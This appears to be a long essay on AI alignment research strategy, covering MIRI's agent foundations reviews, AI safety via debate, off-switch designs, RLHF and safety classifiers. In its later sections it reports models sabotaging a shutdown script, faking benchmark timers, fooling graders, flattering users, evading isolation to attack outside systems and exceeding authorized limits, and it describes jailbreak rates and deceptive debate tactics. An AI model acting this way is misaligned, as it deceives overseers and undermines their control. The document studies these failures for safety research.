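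Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the outside reviewers and the funder's own advisors answered different questions. The reviewers considered whether a paper was new, sound and clear, and how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. They also judged how much it revealed about good reasoning when there isn't time to deduce everything. The advisors considered whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how it might prove relevant or irrelevant to future machine learning systems. The doubts about relevance to AI safety therefore came mainly from the advisors, not from independent academics.

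### Correct but perhaps not useful

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. Its staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The reviewers thought more highly of the paper on systems that reason about themselves. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust a successor that relies on the same system. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built software that handles this by making each successor slightly weaker, so that a version that can survive *n* rounds of checking approves one that can survive *n* − 1. The outside reviewer thought that about 20 people in the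 world could start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on a self-updating program.

"Inductive Coherence" drew more criticism. Its algorithm refines a probability in stages, and one reviewer noted that the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. If stage *n* takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also suspected that no general way exists to calculate how close an estimate is to its final value. If so, someone who had to rely on an early estimate would have little reason to trust it. Soares replied that he and his colleagues were "not looking for practical algorithms". Earlier ideals of induction weren't computable, so he counted an extremely slow algorithm as progress.

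One advisor raised an objection that a faster algorithm would not resolve. The paper's guarantee concerns what a reasoner eventually believes, but a real system computes for a limited time and then acts. The guarantee allows the algorithm to be certain of something false, as long as it would correct itself later. A system that never noticed some patterns, on the other hand, could still be safe if it accurately estimated its own uncertainty.

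As an example of more promising research, the same advisor described a flaw in Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the value of each possible action. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Three-quarters of the time, the higher estimate is 1, and otherwise it is −1. It therefore averages 0.5, which makes the system overconfident. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, which brings the average in this example back to 0. Soares agreed that this was a good area to work on but expected machine learning researchers to cover it without MIRI's help.

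The one serious complaint about correctness concerned "Asymptotic Convergence". An outside reviewer found gaps in a key proof and could not confirm the main result, but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said his co-author Jessica Taylor had posted clarifications. Most of the other published criticism was about whether the results mattered. A counterexample can't settle that, because a theorem can be true without helping anyone build a safe system.

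The advisors generally doubted that solving HRAD's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view that the agenda had limited potential "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

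### Could an outsider have recognized progress?

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If that was right, their reaction is only weak evidence about its progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made important progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of important progress should then lower their estimate only to 47%. But this also means the reviews give a funder very little evidence for judging the work.

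Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, explained before the review why he expected this, in comments that Soares included in an appendix. Yudkowsky thought progress mostly meant stating a problem clearly enough for people to see that it was unsolved. He expected the methods that finally worked to have simple cores that would look obvious afterwards, and he saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

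Yudkowsky's example was utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for giving an AI no incentive to interfere with its off switch. He and Fallenstein had found that the original version failed completely, but he still counted it as a large advance, because before that people had mostly joked that holding the switch might be dangerous. In his account, the proposal and its refutation together were valuable even though they produced no working scheme. A reviewer who grades papers by how hard the theorems are to prove would probably miss this kind of progress. That reviewer would have just as much trouble telling a useful clarification from one that leads to no further progress.

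People also disagreed about whether the papers gave a fair picture. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later said that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written for academic publication. A critic replied that if MIRI had chosen weaker papers because they led up to logical induction, that was a surprising mistake, since outsiders mainly worried about technical quality.

### Two grants and one enthusiastic review

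Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the following year, which was MIRI's largest grant up to then, according to MIRI (2016). It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but rejected this because of its doubts about the research. It said it was making a grant anyway because its own assessment might be wrong, few other funders would support such unusual work, and MIRI had helped draw attention to the alignment problem years earlier. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

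Besides its reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. It was also concerned that only one MIRI staff member, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning, but described this as an intuition.

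In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier amount. One of the two main reasons given in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* was that it had by then made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

The other was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was nearly as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. One enthusiastic reviewer is limited evidence that a research program will succeed, particularly if a funder has asked many people. But the review weakened the inference that strong machine learning researchers saw no value in MIRI's work.

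Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of the advisors' opinions, but it saw a more robust case than before that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the bigger grant didn't mean that the advisors had changed their minds. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI said the funder was open to giving more if other donors contributed enough to keep its share at or below half. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

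### Dewey's probabilities

Open Philanthropy's 2016 account left out most of the reasoning behind its doubts. Dewey supplied his own in an essay in 2017, before the second grant. He had found it hard to get a crisp argument for HRAD out of his conversations with MIRI, and settled on this one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
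2. Without a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Researchers should therefore start by developing such an account.

Dewey agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to be confident in it. He doubted that HRAD would provide such a description. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%, with a question mark after the figure.

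He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The closest example he could find was AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and gives more weight to simpler ones. Two accomplished researchers had told him AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this fell well short of what MIRI hoped for. He also worried that any practical approximation of the axioms would lose the properties that made them attractive.

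Dewey took the shortage of advocates among AI researchers as further evidence against HRAD. He considered whether MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside academia were to blame. He believed something like this had happened with MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was very good philosophy although few philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had shown interest in other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values, so he didn't think communication explained everything.

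Because of these doubts, he gave mature HRAD research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if there were little other alignment research. His estimate was about 10% when he allowed for other research.

Dewey's alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. He drew heavily on Christiano, who argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want to be killed, and that a system with a roughly correct understanding would ask for guidance and improve from there.

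Dewey thought it about 75% likely that research such as this was more promising than HRAD. He called his arguments loose and acknowledged that very little work had been done on the approach. He thought that if a lack of theory caused problems, some would probably show up in earlier systems, where researchers could learn from them. But he accepted that some failures might appear only in highly capable systems.

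A 10% chance was enough for him to want some HRAD research to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand. He also thought it would be wrong to assign only a 1% chance to MIRI's views being closer to the truth than his own.

### MIRI's replies

Soares answered Dewey that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that mishandle this have been a source of security flaws ever since. He did not think advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a safety-conscious project failed, he thought the system would most likely either not work or be visibly misaligned, with nobody knowing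 how to fix it.

Soares disputed less in the 2016 reviews than one might expect. He agreed with the advisors that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He suspected the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than they were about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more optimistic about how easily basic research could change what kind of AI came first. He answered the objection that real systems will rely on rules of thumb by saying that an approximation to a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either.

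Soares also admitted that MIRI's choice of problems depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on. He hoped outsiders could more easily judge these intuitions as MIRI built a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

One commenter on Dewey's essay thought it was premature to compare HRAD with Christiano's approach, because far fewer people had looked for faults in Christiano's. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize than MIRI's. He thought this might more than make up for their having been discussed less. HRAD's theorems were precise, but nobody had specified in similar detail how they would lead to a safe AI system, so it isn't clear that HRAD was more precise than Christiano's approach.

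The commenter also pointed out that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it, and that Open Philanthropy could have consulted people who knew MIRI's work better. This is a fair concern, since Christiano's own approach was the main alternative to MIRI's. But he had worked on MIRI's approach before changing direction, and he was the advisor most sympathetic to it. He thought his own approach had about an even chance of working, and understood MIRI to believe that it obviously couldn't.

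### Later changes at MIRI

MIRI was already changing its research approach during Dewey's review. In 2017 it began new projects that, according to MIRI, relied much more on hands-on programming. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that in 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private by default. Outsiders therefore couldn't assess the private work as they had the five earlier results.

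MIRI reported limited progress on the new projects in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), although they had been the work its leaders were most excited about. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was scaling them back and looking for approaches more likely to solve the alignment problem.

The projects MIRI scaled back were the ones it had started in 2017, and it continued some of the older theoretical work, so this was not clearly a concession that the reviewers had been right about HRAD. The public research MIRI found most interesting that year was also theoretical, according to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, and included infra-Bayesianism, which judges a plan by its worst expected result across a set of probability distributions. In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again and made policy one of its three main objectives, after the release of ChatGPT had made governments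 and the public more willing to discuss extinction risk from AI.

Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, as the advisors thought likely. This makes HRAD look less applicable, but it doesn't settle the advisors' disagreement with Soares. He had also expected people to build the first smarter-than-human systems without understanding how those systems reason, but he and the advisors disagreed about whether anyone could make such a system safe. Neither side's forecast had been tested when Open Philanthropy made its grants.

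## What became of the criticized schemes and of the techniques in use

MIRI's designs were never tested in practice, but other proposals were, and their histories offer a rough check on how well counterexample review predicts practical failure. Researchers found serious counterexamples to AI safety via debate and are still revising it eight years later. Companies trained their products with RLHF, which Christiano had rejected on theoretical grounds.

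### Debate and its repairs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. For example, if someone asks where to go on vacation, one agent might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point, not compare everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

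A mathematical version of debate shows why short debates might be enough. Suppose an agent gives a false count of the primes below a million. It must also give counts for the lower and upper halves that add up to its total, so at least one of these is false. The opponent picks a false one, and the agent splits that range in the same way. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In theory, a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people.

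Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 on debates between people about physics questions. The person defending the wrong answer found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and change the subject | Debaters state separate claims and objections |
| Make true claims that together mislead | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
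| Use an ambiguous phrase and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement |
| Return to the same question forever | Debaters pay part of their score to choose what to discuss next |

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can pick some number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number.

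Barnes and Christiano considered this example too simple to be a real problem, but they also gave a general recipe. The dishonest debater repeatedly makes claims that sound reasonable and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten such claims, about five will be false, and nobody knows which. Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct an argument like this for every physics question they had studied. Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory years earlier, and these experiments confirmed it.

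Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the assumption that an honest debater can compute for an exponentially long time. In their protocol, the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of time, even against an opponent with no time limit, and a person checks a fixed number of steps no matter how long the argument is. But the debaters have to write out all their reasoning in steps that a person could check. For a large computer program, that means documenting how and why every piece works.

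Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to examining only part of an argument. Their protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
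4. The debaters repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that is left.

The estimator no longer has to find a hidden mistake. If the prover can't find it either, the estimator can choose probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from correct ones, so the prover's objections are no better than chance.

In the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an honest prover can still lose if its argument is fragile. If an argument needs 100 independent steps to all be true, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, the conclusion gets only a 37% chance. By contrast, if any two of three independent pieces of evidence are enough, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 97% chance. The protocol therefore works only for claims with a stable argument, one that survives small changes in the probabilities,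 and it rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving call this a loss of usefulness rather than safety. They don't know how often real questions have stable arguments.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but commented that the paper shouldn't change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, since the protocol doesn't solve the examples she had published. Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people. The paper's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of its six authors found and fixed in a version dated July 2026.

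### Do judges get closer to the truth?

Many debate experiments use questions with two possible answers. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one. The table gives the share of correct judgments in four studies:

| Study | Judges | Unaided, or before the debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
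| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters | People | – | 84% | 74% |
| The same study, AI debaters | People | – | 78% | 80% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | People | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| The same study | AI models | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | People | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
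| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Khan and colleagues reported the largest gains, in an experiment where debaters could read a story that the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked the quotations, so part of the benefit probably came from giving the judges reliable information. We can learn little from this setup about obfuscated arguments, where the debaters themselves can't find the mistake. Irving thought experiments since 2018 had generally been too weak to detect this problem.

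Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics unfamiliar to most people and gave their debaters no hidden text. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. With AI models as judges, the results varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

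Debaters can also win through style. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case to influence the judge. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

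*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports significant gains from debate over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, on code and logic tasks. Debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

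The experiments above test debate as an aid to judgment, but the 2018 proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

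This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs the judge favored longer objections, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critic. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but also stopped the critic from making detailed points. The clean scheme thus needed a messy technique, a length limit that nobody had derived from the theory of debate.

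Builders have repaired debate several times, and it remains an active area of research. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic calls it his team's main agenda for helping people understand why a model's answer is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also relies on it. But the published results come from experiments, not from commercial products trained with debate.

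### Two designs for an AI that accepts being switched off

Utility indifference, Armstrong's off-switch proposal, changes how much the AI values being shut down. If the AI expects to score 100 points on its goal if it keeps running and 5 if someone shuts it down, the designers add 95 points to the shutdown case. Both outcomes are then worth 100 points, so the AI gains nothing by blocking the switch or pressing it.

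Unfortunately, the AI also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. If building a helper without a switch saves the AI one point, running becomes worth 101, the correction rises to 96, and the AI builds the helper. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong discussed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and concluded that none of the proposals they had examined met all their requirements.

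In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues published in 2016, a robot is uncertain about what people want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. If the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person always decides correctly, because the person would stop a bad action.

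The counterexample is a robot that is too sure of itself. The table assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

A confident robot does better, by its own estimate, if it ignores the person. In 2018, Ryan Carey gave examples in which a programming error gives a robot wrong beliefs about human goals and so removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot then ignores the switch when people need it to work.

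Researchers have kept working on the shutdown problem without adopting either design as a standard. In 2024, Elliott Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid world to be neutral about how long they run. Evidence from commercial models is ambiguous. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that models stopped resisting in this setup when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

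### What companies deployed

RLHF became standard because it made models much more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, the model it was based on, 85% of the time. People also preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. But RLHF was a partial solution, since the trained models still made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

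Later that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human ratings with written principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers train it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers use its choices to provide the reward for further training. The principles are easy to read, but developers still have to measure how the trained model behaves.

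Companies have also added classifiers, smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. In January 2025, Anthropic published results for classifiers aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. A year later, Anthropic reported a version that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the computation.

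These classifiers would fail the worst-case criterion. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Still, the classifiers made attacks much harder, and within a year engineers had made them much cheaper to run. They could not have done so if the first successful attack had ended the project.

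### Searching for fixes automatically

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far this kind of trial and error can go. In work from Anthropic's fellowship program, published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. They measured progress on each test as

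(score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over several tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agents repeated a run in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

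The agents' fixes were partial, closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two full runs on sycophancy. The check for side effects could also miss substantial losses. The models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five, but the tests were too small to distinguish these drops from chance.

Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for how models behave in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They chose failures that people can already measure, and contrasted these with hard-to-supervise problems such as ELK. Their agents could find a model that scores well on a deception test, but the test can't detect a model that deceives only when nobody can check. Critics of builder-breaker review can fairly cite the study as evidence that measurement produces quick progress, though it doesn't cover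 the cases ARC designed its review for.

### Did human feedback fail as Christiano predicted?

In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects human feedback because of a story in which people rate videos of what an AI predicts will happen, and the AI secretly gathers resources and fakes the footage in ways they can't detect. He also suggested smaller variations, such as one where an AI designing a computer cluster might corrupt the benchmarks people use to measure the cluster's performance.

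A small-scale version of the problem had already appeared in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were developing RLHF. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched it on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Experiments had therefore revealed the basic problem before Christiano wrote the story, and his contribution was to extend it to systems that people can't supervise.

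Later studies measured the problem in language models. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred these answers to correct ones. When a user questioned a correct answer, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Evaluators with a few minutes per question approved incorrect answers more often after the training, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks.

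The problem has also affected a public product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Models also exploit automated scoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was told to speed up a program but instead changed the timer so that the program always looked fast, which closely resembles Christiano's corrupted benchmarks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models can easily learn during training to fool AI math graders with ordinary wrong solutions.

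In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, after a brief independent investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

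The evidence supports some parts of Christiano's story much better than others:

| Part of the story | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training rewards what looks good to evaluators | Strong, from experiments and a withdrawn product update |
| A system interferes with how people measure its performance | Strong in tests, with a related attack on outside systems in July 2026 |
| People can't detect the interference | Weak, because people found the known cases |
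| A system secretly gathers resources and maintains a false picture of the world | No known case |

The third row is hard to test, because nobody would have a record of interference that stayed hidden. People noticed the July attack quickly, though. Hugging Face disclosed it three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. That incident and o3's altered timer also involved evaluations with set tasks, not people rating videos, so they support the broader claim that a capable system exploits whatever people use to score it more than the specific claim about human feedback.

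### How much the two records can tell us

Critics of counterexample review can point out that most methods in use today are messy. RLHF failed Christiano's review but later made language models useful to the public. If the field had dropped RLHF in 2021, it would have lost a lot of practical experience, including much of the evidence about how RLHF fails. Christiano didn't recommend dropping it, but anyone who took his rejection as a forecast that RLHF wouldn't work would have been wrong.

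Defenders can reply that the failures people described on paper did appear. Obfuscated arguments turned up in real debates, and models trained on ratings learned to please the people who rated them. A developer who had taken Christiano's story seriously would have looked for both sycophancy and tampering with benchmarks before they became common. This is good evidence that the review can identify what to watch for, but weaker evidence about how often breakers are right, because people are more likely to remember the stories that came true. Many of ARC's other stories, including the human simulator, concern models that nobody has built yet or that nobody can yet inspect well enough to check.

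Commercial demand also complicates the comparison. Companies adopted RLHF because it makes models follow instructions, which customers want, and it would have spread even if it did nothing for safety in extreme cases. Debate is most valuable when people can't check an answer themselves, and until recently companies had less reason to pay for help with such cases.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the worst cases. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, has been public for almost four years. If systems like it had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 81% chance of seeing none in four years. With a 1% annual chance, the figure would be 96%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore do little to distinguish the two risks, even though one is five times the other. The risk could also rise as models become more capable, and then even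 a long safe period with weaker ones would be a poor guide. Debate has no better record, because it hasn't yet been tested in a widely used product.

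## The argument that catastrophic stakes justify the preference

Critics of counterexample review can point to methods that failed on paper and then worked well enough to sell. Defenders can accept this and still want a harsh filter, because the systems they worry about could do damage that nobody can undo. They combine the size of that loss with four claims:

- A capable AI system may search for flaws in its safeguards, so it is little comfort that a flaw is rare.
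- A first serious failure may leave no chance of a second attempt.
- Several imperfect safeguards may all fail in the same situation.
- If nobody can work out why a method succeeds, nobody can say beforehand where it will stop succeeding.

Someone who accepts all four claims has a good reason to prefer an analyzable scheme that has survived attack over a messy technique with a good record. Without those claims, the size of the loss does little to justify that preference.

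### Security mindset

Yudkowsky made much of this case in two fictional dialogues about computer security. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. Coral says many programmers have "ordinary paranoia", meaning they imagine attacks and block them one by one. People with a security mindset also question the assumptions behind their belief that a system is safe, and try to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on those assumptions.

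Her example is a file of passwords. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be safer, but thinks they would add little, because an attacker who has found the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk. She would instead store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares it with the stored hash. The file no longer contains any passwords, so the system can stay secure even if somebody reads it.

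Coral would still try to stop attackers from reading the file, as a second line of defense. But she wants one main defense that ought to work by itself. She describes an amateur who applies twenty homemade codes in a row, hoping at least one will work, and says an intern at the National Security Agency would crack them all in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky also gave an AI example, in which someone had told him that a system was unlikely to improve itself very fast. He replied that its designers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself at a set limit until a programmer had checked the progress. If that mechanism worked, the speed of improvement would no longer matter.

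A developer could add a limit like this to a messy system, so having a security mindset does not mean preferring clean schemes in general. Someone with that mindset prefers a clean scheme when it rests on fewer or safer assumptions. But a clean scheme can rest on a single bad assumption, and Coral herself says two true assumptions are better than one false one.

### Robust plans

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski describes the builder-breaker game as a good way to understand security mindset. The builder argues that a plan is safe, and Demski calls the plan robust if the argument meets at least these conditions:

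1. It states its assumptions clearly.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
3. There are as few assumptions as possible.
4. Every step of the reasoning is sound.
5. The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

The number of assumptions matters because small doubts add up, as they do over the many steps of a fragile debate argument. Demski also defines a safety margin, the number of assumptions that can fail without ruining the case for safety. Suppose a plan has three assumptions and three separate safety arguments, each using a different pair. If any one assumption is false, one argument still stands, so the margin is one. If each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being true, a single argument holds 90% of the time, but at least one of the three holds 99.3% of the time. Demski warns that people can inflate the margin by counting arguments that aren't conclusive.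 He would be very glad to have even a single convincing argument for a single safety measure, which would have a margin of zero.

He wants this much rigor mostly because he can easily imagine a failure so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. He acknowledges that some projects don't need robust plans, and that anyone who doubts the arguments for AI risk will doubt that AI safety needs such plans.

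### What the size of the loss proves

Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a gain *G* if its safety method works and a loss *L* if it fails, while holding back brings neither. If the method works with probability *p*, deploying is worthwhile on average only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. This gives a threshold:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

| Size of the loss | Chance of success needed |
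|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |
| 999 times the gain | 99.9% |

A method that works 80% of the time is good enough only if the loss from failure is less than four times the gain from success. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance in the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where Coral says that if software can't destroy anything important, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of limited resources. A commenter with experience in fraud prevention added that banks tolerate a steady amount of fraud because it is a tiny part of their costs and they can reimburse customers.

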